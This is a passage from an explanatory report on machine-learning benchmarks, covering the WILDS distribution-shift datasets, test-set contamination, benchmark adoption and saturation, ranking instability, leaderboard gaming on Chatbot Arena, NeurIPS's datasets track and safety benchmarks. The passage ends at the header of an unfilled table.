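The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where each training step changes only the weights of features that occur in the training data. If no training picture contains snow, training leaves the pre-trained weights for snow unchanged, so good pre-training still helps when snow appears later. But a misleading cue occurs throughout the training data. In the earlier example of birds on land and water, training gives the background a weight of about 2.9 whatever its starting weight. Better pre-training would make no difference there unless it gave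 the network a better feature for the bird itself.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments supported the rule. They also found that pre-training and bias-correction methods help with different failures, so it makes sense to combine them. Fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the misleading cue could produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset with it.

The results on WILDS roughly fit the rule. Larger pre-trained networks helped a lot with photos from new cameras, which have unfamiliar backgrounds. The default model for online comments was also pre-trained, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 56.0% until researchers rebalanced the training data. The rule is harder to apply to camera traps than this suggests, because backgrounds are both misleading cues in training and unfamiliar in testing.

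### Has the network already seen the test domains?

A network pre-trained on much of the web may do well on a "new" domain because its training data already covered that domain. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that even pre-training on ImageNet's labels can leak information about the test data, and so can using the test domain to choose settings.

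Piotr Teterwak, Kate Saenko and colleagues divided the test images in the DomainBed datasets by how well a pre-trained network already matched each image with the name of its category. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the rest. Much of the apparent progress in domain generalization may therefore have come from better pre-training.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP forget the picture styles in DomainNet. They trained it until it could no longer tell DomainNet's pictures from random noise, and also trained it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a version trained only on the captioned images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell much less, from 52.0% to 48.8%.

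CLIP's success on sketches seems to depend partly on having learned about sketches. The experiment may exaggerate this dependence, because a network that had never seen a sketch would not have learned to confuse sketches with noise. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the original CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The fine-tuned model was less accurate on datasets less like ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between unfamiliarity and accuracy.

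This kind of contamination is probably a smaller problem for WILDS than for collections of sketches and cartoons. Without fine-tuning, the smaller CLIP network scored 11.0 on new cameras and 18.7% in the worst region of the satellite data. On PatchCamelyon, a similar yes-or-no test with tumor images, it was right 56.5% of the time. It clearly had not learned the answers, but it may have seen similar pictures without informative captions, and features learned from those could help after fine-tuning.

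### How much did WILDS itself cause?

People still use WILDS regularly, but more as a source of data than as a contest. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 564 stars and 129 forks (copies made by other programmers) for the WILDS code. Researchers also reuse the models the WILDS team released. *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity* (2024) used 34 of the camera-trap models to study ways to judge how well a model will do on new data.

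Many recent papers depart from the official rules, which makes it hard to track progress:

- *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) left out every combination of domain and label with fewer than 100 examples. On camera traps, this removes many of the rare animals that the official score was meant to protect.
- *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used a lighter setup than the official high-resolution one, and warns against comparing its results with the leaderboard.
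- Jiang and colleagues trained on 64 cameras instead of 243, and ERM scored only 11.2 on new ones.

The data has also become harder to get. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* used a copy of the tumor images from another website because the official download site was unreachable. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) used the same copy.

Some departures are improvements. *PRISM* (2026) compares eight networks pre-trained on medical slides and tests transfer between all twenty ordered pairs of the five hospitals, so its conclusions do not depend on one unusual test hospital. It found that how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy depended mostly on the test hospital.

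Most of the methods behind the highest scores were not developed in response to WILDS. OpenAI released CLIP a month after the first WILDS paper appeared, so WILDS is very unlikely to have influenced it. FLYP and AutoFT are general methods for fine-tuning networks like CLIP. Choi and colleagues tested AutoFT on nine distribution shifts, of which five used variants of ImageNet and only two came from WILDS.

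WILDS influenced some methods more directly. Choi and colleagues note that DomainBed and WILDS had suggested using validation data from other domains to choose settings, and AutoFT takes this idea further. Of the people who worked on WILDS, Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh helped develop Copy-Paste, Percy Liang worked on Kumar and colleagues' study of fine-tuning, and Chelsea Finn worked on AutoFT. They might have studied distribution shift anyway, but Copy-Paste addresses camera backgrounds so specifically that it probably required a dataset like the one in WILDS.

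Progress on two of the three datasets has been much slower than on ImageNet, where the winning error rate fell by 86% between 2011 and 2015. On camera traps, the distance from a perfect score fell by 30% in about three years, from 69 points to 48, and the error in the worst region of the satellite data fell by 29%. On the tumor images, error had fallen by 87% by 2022, about as much as on ImageNet. These comparisons are rough because the scores measure different things. WILDS also attracted less competition than ImageNet. In December 2022, two years after WILDS appeared, the fourth-best camera-trap entry on its leaderboard was only two points better than the original baseline.

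## Do new benchmarks usually lead to progress?

Most new benchmarks lead to little measurable progress, because few researchers keep using them. In a survey of 3,765 benchmarks, about half had results from three or more dates, and only about one in six had enough record scores to show a trend. Popular benchmarks tend to become less useful over time. In a 2026 survey, nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks no longer clearly separated the leading models.

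### How many benchmarks catch on

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses data from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded benchmark scores. Of the 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks with any results, 1,935 had results from at least three different dates.

Ott and colleagues then looked at 654 benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over a year or more. Some of these use several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves of record scores, which a program sorted by shape. The record rose steadily in 43% of the curves, rose early and then levelled off in 35%, and stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump in 22%.

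A curve can level off because models have reached the best possible score, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. The curve's shape alone doesn't show which of these happened, so 35% is not a rate of saturation. The late jumps also make it risky to dismiss a benchmark early. ImageNet's contest, for example, looked unpromising after its second year.

The survey's coverage is patchy. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers, found record results in 14, and estimated that the website had captured about a third of all record results. With only 14 such papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Some benchmarks that look abandoned were therefore probably still in use. But the survey also leaves out benchmarks with no reported results, so it overstates adoption.

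Benchmarks can also miss what people need. In a separate study, Ott's group compared the available medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI to take over. Clinicians most urgently wanted help with documentation and administrative work, but there were no benchmarks for either.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same website to measure how unevenly researchers use datasets. They examined 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this measure for inequality of income. If researchers have used n datasets x₁, x₂, …, xₙ times, then, with a correction for small samples,

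G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of datasets) / ((n − 1) × total uses)

G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. For example, four datasets with 24, 10, 4 and 2 uses give G = 72 / (3 × 40) = 0.6. The median task in 2020 also had a G of 0.6. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though it rose less in language research.

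Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. This count leaves out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose origin was missing from the publication database. If they were included, seven institutions would account for more than half.

Researchers also often borrow datasets from other tasks instead of using ones made for their own. In the median vision task, 72% of the papers that used a dataset had borrowed it, compared with 27% in language research. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their models on a dataset designed for that task.

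Some concentration is necessary, since researchers cannot compare methods if everyone uses different data. Large datasets are also expensive, and some require medical records or driving logs that few institutions have. But a new benchmark from a little-known university is evidently unlikely to be widely used. The figures do not show whether this is because well-known institutions build better datasets or because their names attract users.

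### Protein structures

The best-known success outside vision and language is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a biology contest held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory is slow. Entrants try to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers.

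Google's laboratory DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold in 2018 and a new version in 2020. According to Koch and Peterson, the second entry effectively solved the prediction task. They quote the structural biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who thought protein structure suited DeepMind because the problem already had "clear objectives and metrics", which is rare in science.

CASP probably helped attract DeepMind and made its success hard to dispute. But the contest had run for 24 years before DeepMind entered, so a good test was not enough. AlphaFold also needed modern neural networks and a public archive of well over 100,000 known protein structures to train on. CASP resembles ImageNet in this respect, except that the training data came from decades of laboratory work rather than from the benchmark's creators.

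Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold succeeded at predicting a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the protein folds, so biologists are no closer to understanding that process.

A similar contest in social science was much less successful. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues asked researchers to predict how children's lives would turn out, using data from a long-running study of families. Machine learning made little progress, which Koch and Peterson attribute to the sparsity of the data. A clear task and a fair test do not help much if the data lack the information needed to make the predictions.

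### Does the choice of tasks decide who wins?

When a benchmark combines several tasks, the winner can depend on which ones its creators happened to include. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested this on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English-language tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They ranked about 55 models by their scores on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

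Dehghani and colleagues call it a lottery when a method looks better than its rivals because it suits the accepted tasks, and then attracts more users and tuning, which improve it further.

However, many of the 55 models were minor variants of one design, such as ones with a different formula inside each unit. Such similar models are likely to change rank when half the tasks are removed, and six winners out of 55 is not many. The result is better evidence against trusting small leads than against benchmarks in general. *Position* adds that changing a model's random starting point can alter its results by more than the gains researchers report.

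Newer studies of language models find that the broad order of a leaderboard is more stable than the ranks of individual models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways, 100 times over. The leaderboard kept its overall structure, but individual models moved, and the best choice of model sometimes changed. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), one of the safest models stayed between ranks 11 and 13 on every benchmark, while a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. The models in the middle moved most, and those are the ones users most need to compare precisely.

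Even benchmarks for the same task can rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of a software flaw and identify who was behind an attack. The rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29 on the first task and 0.24 on the second. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks put 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. They had incompatible rules for extracting an answer from a model's text and for handling alternative names of the same attacker, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with the models' abilities.

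Without shared benchmarks, the choice of test could easily have even more influence on which methods look best. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers on recommender systems have more freedom to choose their own datasets and scoring, so they can pick a test that suits their method. They also credit unified benchmarks with "incredible progress" and want to improve them rather than abolish them.

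### Finite tests and general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to treating a finite test as a measure of general ability. Its title comes from a children's book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world.

GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, is one of their main examples. Its full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, suggests broad coverage, but its creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and kept nine tasks largely for practical reasons such as licensing. All nine are in English, and none tests how well a model understands what a speaker implies without saying it. ImageNet's coverage is also limited, since an earlier audit found that 45% of the images with an identifiable location came from the United States and 1% from China.

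Companies have used benchmark scores to support sweeping claims. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called this a milestone "toward general AI". Raji and colleagues would limit benchmarks to specific practical tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a model's errors or writing test questions that each target one skill.

This objection concerns what people infer from a score, and it is compatible with using the score to compare methods. ImageNet's photographs are not a fair sample of the visual world, but its ranking of network designs held on very different images. GLUE likewise helped establish BERT, a language model whose pre-training and fine-tuning approach soon spread through the field. Raji and colleagues do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, and consider ImageNet essential to the rise of deep learning.

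### One style of research

A field that judges work mainly by accuracy may neglect everything else. Koch and Peterson argue that if researchers need a record score to publish, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method. They estimated how often researchers published on different methods between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning grew sharply in 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed flat even though the field was growing rapidly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the "path of least resistance", because it reliably raised scores and a new idea might not.

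Something similar happened with chess in the 1960s. According to a history that Raji and colleagues cite, AI researchers used the game as a test of intelligence. They concentrated on searching through long sequences of moves, which won games, and neglected other approaches.

But Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone do not narrow a field. Between 1987 and 2011, benchmarks spread through machine learning, and several families of methods flourished at the same time because they were similarly accurate with the data and computers then available. The field narrowed when one method gained much more than the others from larger datasets and faster chips.

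Benchmarks have also helped unfashionable methods. Many linguists dismissed statistical speech recognition as "dumb engineering" in the 1980s. Years of debate had not settled the matter when DARPA held its first contest in 1987. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical system won decisively.

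Nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money and effort. Koch and Peterson say the best argument for the narrow approach may be that it has brought the field closer to general AI.

### What changed with language models

Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that ImageNet's ranking was trustworthy because of three conditions that no longer hold for language models. Models in the ImageNet contest mostly trained on the same images, performed one task, and were worse at identifying the right answers than the people who checked their output.

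Language models train on much of the internet, and outsiders rarely know exactly what is in a model's training data. One model may have trained on the test questions or similar ones, while another has not. Suppose a score is the sum of ability and preparation. Model A has 50 points of ability and 15 of preparation, so it scores 65. Model B has 58 and 2, so it scores 60 and ranks below A, although B is more able.

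Language models can also attempt almost any task, so benchmarks now combine results from many tasks into one ranking. GLUE averages the scores, a method that *State-of-the-Art* describes as somewhat arbitrary. An average treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

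Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids this problem, but it means that adding a weak model can change the order of the models above it. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and B beats A on two. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.4, and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weaker model C, which comes last on the first three tasks but falls between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, while B's is still 1.6, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top models, and that the problem necessarily gets worse as the tasks become more varied.

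Developers can exploit merged rankings. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on benchmark datasets as a form of vote manipulation, where a developer chooses which tasks to train on and how intensively. In the example without C, B's developer could take the lead by overtaking A on just one more task.

As models surpass the people who grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges. These judges are biased toward their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

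### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt corrects for unequal preparation by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. In the example, if fine-tuning raises both models to 15 points of preparation, A scores 65 and B scores 73, so they rank in the right order.

There is some evidence that preparing models equally before testing makes benchmark rankings more consistent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models. The rankings differed when the models took the tests directly, but agreed much better after equal preparation. Earlier work had found the same with ordinary fine-tuning, which requires a training set for each task. The 2026 paper instead uses a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that doesn't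 need these training sets, and reports that it was also more stable on a reasoning benchmark.

Agreement between rankings is encouraging but does not prove that they are right. A model whose developer used far more practice material than the shared training provides would still keep part of its advantage. The method also requires training each model, which companies often do not allow for their best ones. Finally, many users want to use a model as it is, and the method does not measure how well it does that. For them, A is the better choice in the example because it scores higher today.

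### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, has no fixed test set. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and by 2025 companies and journalists treated the ratings as a standard measure of quality.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and luck typically shifted each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-rated one is genuine, but a company that submits only one version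 gets neither that gain nor the boost from luck.

The data were unevenly shared too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The better model may well please people who ask such questions, but its higher rating is weaker evidence of how useful it is for other purposes.

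The site had also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. This matters because two models that were never matched against each other can be compared only through shared opponents, and each removal leaves fewer of those. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

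### How fast benchmarks wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, most of which major developers use in their own reports. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions, n:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

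An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. A benchmark's age made little difference to whether it was saturated. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

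The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides the variance by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide it by √n so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. On a test with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, their formula gives a standard error of 4 points and an index of 0.78, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. The usual formula gives 0.4 points and an index of almost zero. When the team tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks was much the same.

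This also weakens the evidence for their advice to use larger test sets. They found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but the index automatically falls as questions are added, so part of that finding follows from the index's definition. The advice is still sound, since more questions make small differences easier to detect.

Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret, which is too few to show much. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend updating benchmarks regularly. However, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that Hardt's group proved progress can stall after a few rounds of adding examples that the current models get wrong.

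If a benchmark is sound, saturation may simply mean that models have learned the task. But rapid saturation is weak evidence that the benchmark caused the improvement, because language models tend to improve at many tasks together. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a single common factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across the security tasks.

### Which benchmarks did progress follow?

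The most systematic evidence on what makes a benchmark succeed is about its popularity, not the progress it leads to. Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used and 20 of the least used datasets among those with first results in 2018.

| Feature | Most used | Least used |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reporting results (median) | 14 | 2 |
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Separate sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 |
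| Own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a leading company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Began as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

These differences suggest that versatility, a leaderboard and a well-known institution help a dataset to spread, but cause and effect are uncertain. Popularity can itself make a dataset more versatile, because people find new uses for it, and a team that expects wide interest is more likely to build a leaderboard. The comparison for competitions is between two datasets and three, which is too few to support a conclusion.

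The evidence on whether benchmarks lead to progress comes only from individual cases. The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether researchers had enough informative training data. ImageNet supplied such data, and CASP's entrants could get it elsewhere. Highleyman's punch cards, PASCAL and the contest on children's lives all had a clear task and a fair test, but too little data for the methods that researchers wanted to use. Successful benchmarks also set a problem that many people already wanted to solve, and existing scores were low enough for a better method to stand out.

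This evidence is weak because it rests on a handful of cases that people remember for how they turned out, and common features are easy to find once we know which benchmarks succeeded. Training data also cannot explain when progress came, since AlexNet appeared three years after ImageNet, and AlphaFold appeared much longer after CASP began. A stronger test would rate new benchmarks on these features when they appear, then follow all of them for several years, including those that nobody adopts.

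## Does benchmark design get too little recognition?

Conferences gave benchmark design too little recognition before 2021, but it is much harder to argue that they still do. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now has a separate track for such work, which received 1,995 submissions in 2025. People who label the data, look for faults in existing benchmarks or keep them usable still get little credit.

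The argument for more recognition has three premises: good benchmarks matter a great deal, researchers make too few of them, and more credit would lead to more good ones. ImageNet is good evidence for the first premise, since computer vision might have turned to deep learning some years later without it. But most new benchmarks have little measurable effect, so nearly all the benefit comes from a small number of them. For the argument to hold, more credit would have to produce more benchmarks like ImageNet.

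### The low status of data work

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems for uses such as cancer detection and wildlife protection. The paper's title, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, quotes an interviewee who worked on health care in India. Interviewees reported that work on models brought prestige, publications and better jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and rarely rewarded. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. Courses mostly used small, clean datasets, but 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

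Almost all of them (92%) had seen a data problem cause further trouble later. In one case, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use because of small specks of dust. Another team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After patrollers disputed its predictions, the team learned that most of the known attacks were missing from its data.

The interviews are good evidence that data work has low status, but only indirect evidence about benchmarks. Most interviewees were building products and talking about training data, and only nine of the 53 worked in universities. A benchmark has a name and a paper that others can cite, so its creators can claim credit more easily than someone who cleans a company's data.

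Joaquin Vanschoren, a computer scientist in Eindhoven who helped set up the NeurIPS track, gives more direct evidence in *Benchmarking (in) AI research*. He reports that of 1,903 papers accepted in one year, four introduced new datasets and ten introduced benchmarks, together less than 1%. His slides give the year as 2021, but NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 and more than 2,300 in 2021, so the count almost certainly describes 2020, the last conference before the track opened.

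The count could be low even if many people were building benchmarks. NeurIPS reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, but a dataset's website often reveals this. According to Vanschoren, reviewers had rejected most good work on datasets because of such rules alone. Some benchmarks were also published elsewhere, including ImageNet and WILDS.

### What happened when NeurIPS offered credit

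NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. The track's founders thought it would be difficult to establish new rewards, such as credit for downloads, so they used one that researchers already wanted, a NeurIPS paper. They let authors reveal their names and asked reviewers to check each dataset's documentation, license, accessibility and maintenance plan. In its first year the track accepted 174 of almost 500 submissions.

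NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the Datasets and Benchmarks track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. In 2024 the track accepted about 460 papers, or 25.3% of submissions, almost the same rate as the main conference's 25.8%.

The number of accepted papers on datasets and benchmarks rose from 14 in 2020 to about 460 in 2024, while the main conference less than tripled in size between 2020 and 2025. This rise in benchmark papers is the best evidence that researchers respond to credit. Some of the increase, though, must be work that would otherwise have appeared elsewhere. The track also accepts tools and studies of existing benchmarks, which the count of 14 may not include. And language models created demand for new tests in the same years, so researchers would probably have built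 many of them anyway.

It is harder to tell whether credit also produced better benchmarks. Vanschoren reports that quite a few of the track's datasets are no longer accessible, often because their creators gave little thought to hosting. Since 2025, authors have had to put datasets on a lasting public site and describe them in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. In a NeurIPS survey, 63% of 851 authors thought these rules had improved quality. Only 155 of 2,680 reviewers answered, and 11% of those had judged submissions from the paper alone. The true share may well be higher, because careless reviewers are probably less likely to fill in a survey.

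The quality of a new benchmark is also hard to judge. According to the 2025 chairs, a dataset is rarely simply wrong in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, so reviewers' scores tended to be high and close together. Reviewers also had no agreed way to compare a dataset that fills a gap in a small field with one for a popular problem. The chairs asked senior colleagues to rank the papers and to explain in writing the merits of any that scored below average.

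In 2026 the track became the Evaluations and Datasets track because, NeurIPS says, researchers' conclusions often depend as much on how they test models as on the models themselves. The track now explicitly welcomes papers that find faults in existing benchmarks, repeat earlier tests or report negative results. Anyone who releases a large dataset must also explain which claims it can support. Under the NeurIPS call for papers, review is again anonymous by default, except for datasets whose origin cannot be hidden. NeurIPS (2026) also requires authors to use the Croissant file to describe how they created a dataset and what its limitations are, which few did when it was voluntary.

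### Citations and prizes

ImageNet's creators have received a great deal of recognition. The 2009 paper has tens of thousands of citations, fewer than the AlexNet paper's more than 100,000, but both are among the most cited papers in computer science. In 2019 a leading vision conference named the ImageNet paper the most influential work from ten years earlier, and AlexNet won a similar prize at NeurIPS in 2022. The organizers of the ImageNet contest won a 2016 award named after Mark Everingham, who ran PASCAL VOC. Fei-Fei Li shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and four others.

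Most of this recognition came a decade or more after Li took the risk as a new assistant professor. A young researcher choosing between a dataset and a new method has to think about the next job, so a prize ten years later is a weak incentive. ImageNet is also the most successful benchmark in the field, so its fame is weak evidence of how the creators of an ordinary good benchmark fare.

Newer awards recognize work sooner. In 2025, one of the four best papers at NeurIPS came from the datasets and benchmarks track. The paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, tests how alike different language models' answers are when a question has many good answers. Counting runners-up, the track won one of seven awards with about 9% of the submissions. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) lists three of nine awards for the track, chosen from 15 candidates, while the six main-track awards were chosen from about 85. The chairs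 of each track pick their own winners, so these numbers mainly reflect a decision to set prizes aside for this kind of work.

Some prize money also goes to people who build benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran a competition called SafeBench with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, and announced the winners in 2025. With Scale AI, it also offered $500,000 to people who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for language models. Both sums are smaller than the million dollars that Netflix once paid for beating a single benchmark.

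### Why one weak part can sink a benchmark

Giving people credit for benchmarks can only produce good ones if they know how to build them. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue that a benchmark's qualities multiply instead of adding up, so one bad quality can prevent the benchmark from having any impact. Hendrycks directs the center and has created several widely used benchmarks.

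Suppose we rate a benchmark from 0 to 1 on six qualities they mention: ease of use, low cost, connection to a real problem, tractability, resistance to cheating, and room for new methods to raise the score. If impact is the product of the ratings, a benchmark with 0.9 on everything has an impact of

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If it is so expensive to run that its rating for cost falls to 0.1, the impact becomes

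0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

although the average rating falls only from 0.9 to 0.77. Multiplication also makes outcomes very unequal. A benchmark with 0.6 on everything has an impact of about 0.05, less than a tenth of the first one's. Popularity then widens the difference, because researchers prefer benchmarks that others already use. Hendrycks and Woodside offer no data for this model, but it fits the fact that a few datasets account for most use.

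Much of their advice is about making a benchmark pleasant to work with:

- The result should be a single familiar number with a clear minimum and maximum.
- Current models should score low, so that researchers see room for improvement.
- The software should work without much training, and the benchmark should not combine several fields, because few researchers know them all.
- The first paper should include a simple baseline and a method that beats it.

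They also want a test set large enough to reliably detect a 1% improvement, which they say usually means at least a few thousand examples. That is enough only if models make similar mistakes, as ImageNet's networks do. For the earlier pair of models with accuracies of 75% and 76%, the standard error of the difference on 3,000 examples would be 0.4 points if their mistakes mostly overlap and 1.1 points if their mistakes are independent.

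WILDS follows only part of this advice. It has convenient software and low starting scores, but it combines photographs, text, molecules and code, and it reports ten separate scores. Its first paper also had no new method that beat standard training. This may be one reason WILDS attracted less competition than ImageNet. But keeping only the datasets on which some method helped would have hidden how badly existing methods worked.

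Some of the advice is debatable. Hendrycks and Woodside warn against updating a benchmark often, because old and new scores would no longer be comparable, while Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates because models saturate benchmarks so quickly. Hendrycks and Woodside drafted their advice in 2022, when saturation was less of a problem. They also call it "a very bad idea" to report only separate scores without an average. A single number makes a benchmark easier to adopt, but it doesn't show which tasks a model is bad at.

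### How existing benchmarks measure up

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, in *BetterBench*, graded 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from earlier literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. For each criterion, a benchmark got 15 points for meeting it fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for only mentioning the issue and 0 for ignoring it. At least two people graded each benchmark and had to agree on the result.

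| Stage | Example of a criterion | Average score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Experts in the subject took part | 10.7 |
| Implementation | A script reproduces the published results | 6.1 |
| Documentation | The creators specify a license | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users have a way to report problems | 9.7 |

Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and four more had one for only some of the results. Fourteen did not test the same model more than once or report any statistical uncertainty, so readers cannot tell whether a small lead on those benchmarks is real or due to chance.

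MMLU scored lowest, at 5.5. It tests knowledge of 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions and was for years one of the most cited measures of language models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

Hendrycks, one of the people best known for advice on benchmarks, created MMLU, the benchmark that Reuel and colleagues graded lowest. The grade is compatible with his advice, because Reuel and colleagues mostly graded documentation, code and upkeep, while Hendrycks and Woodside describe what attracts users. MMLU gives a single accuracy figure, covers a wide range of subjects, and was very hard for models when it appeared. It seems a benchmark can become extremely influential without good documentation or careful statistics.

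The grades don't rank benchmarks by how well they measure what they are supposed to measure. Every criterion counts equally, so naming a contact person earns as many points as involving experts in the design. Reuel and colleagues say judging whether a test captures a concept would take specialists in each subject.

They attribute the faults to developers not knowing what a good benchmark requires, and offer a checklist. But several of the missing items, such as code comments, take little effort, and developers may also have skipped them because nobody asked for them. A conference can fix that by rejecting papers that lack these items, as NeurIPS now does when the data is missing.

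### Measuring AI safety

Hendrycks and Woodside argue at the start of their essay that if researchers compete on whatever has a clear score, whoever defines the score can influence what thousands of others work on. This gives people who work on AI safety a particular reason to build benchmarks, since a small group could draw many researchers into safety by giving them a good target. But a benchmark that measures something other than safety could lead those researchers to work on the wrong thing.

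Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is in general. Hendrycks was one of the researchers. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's score on one benchmark, rescaled so that all benchmarks have the same average and spread. A standard technique, principal component analysis, sets the weights w so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case 71%. The team then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer.

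| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
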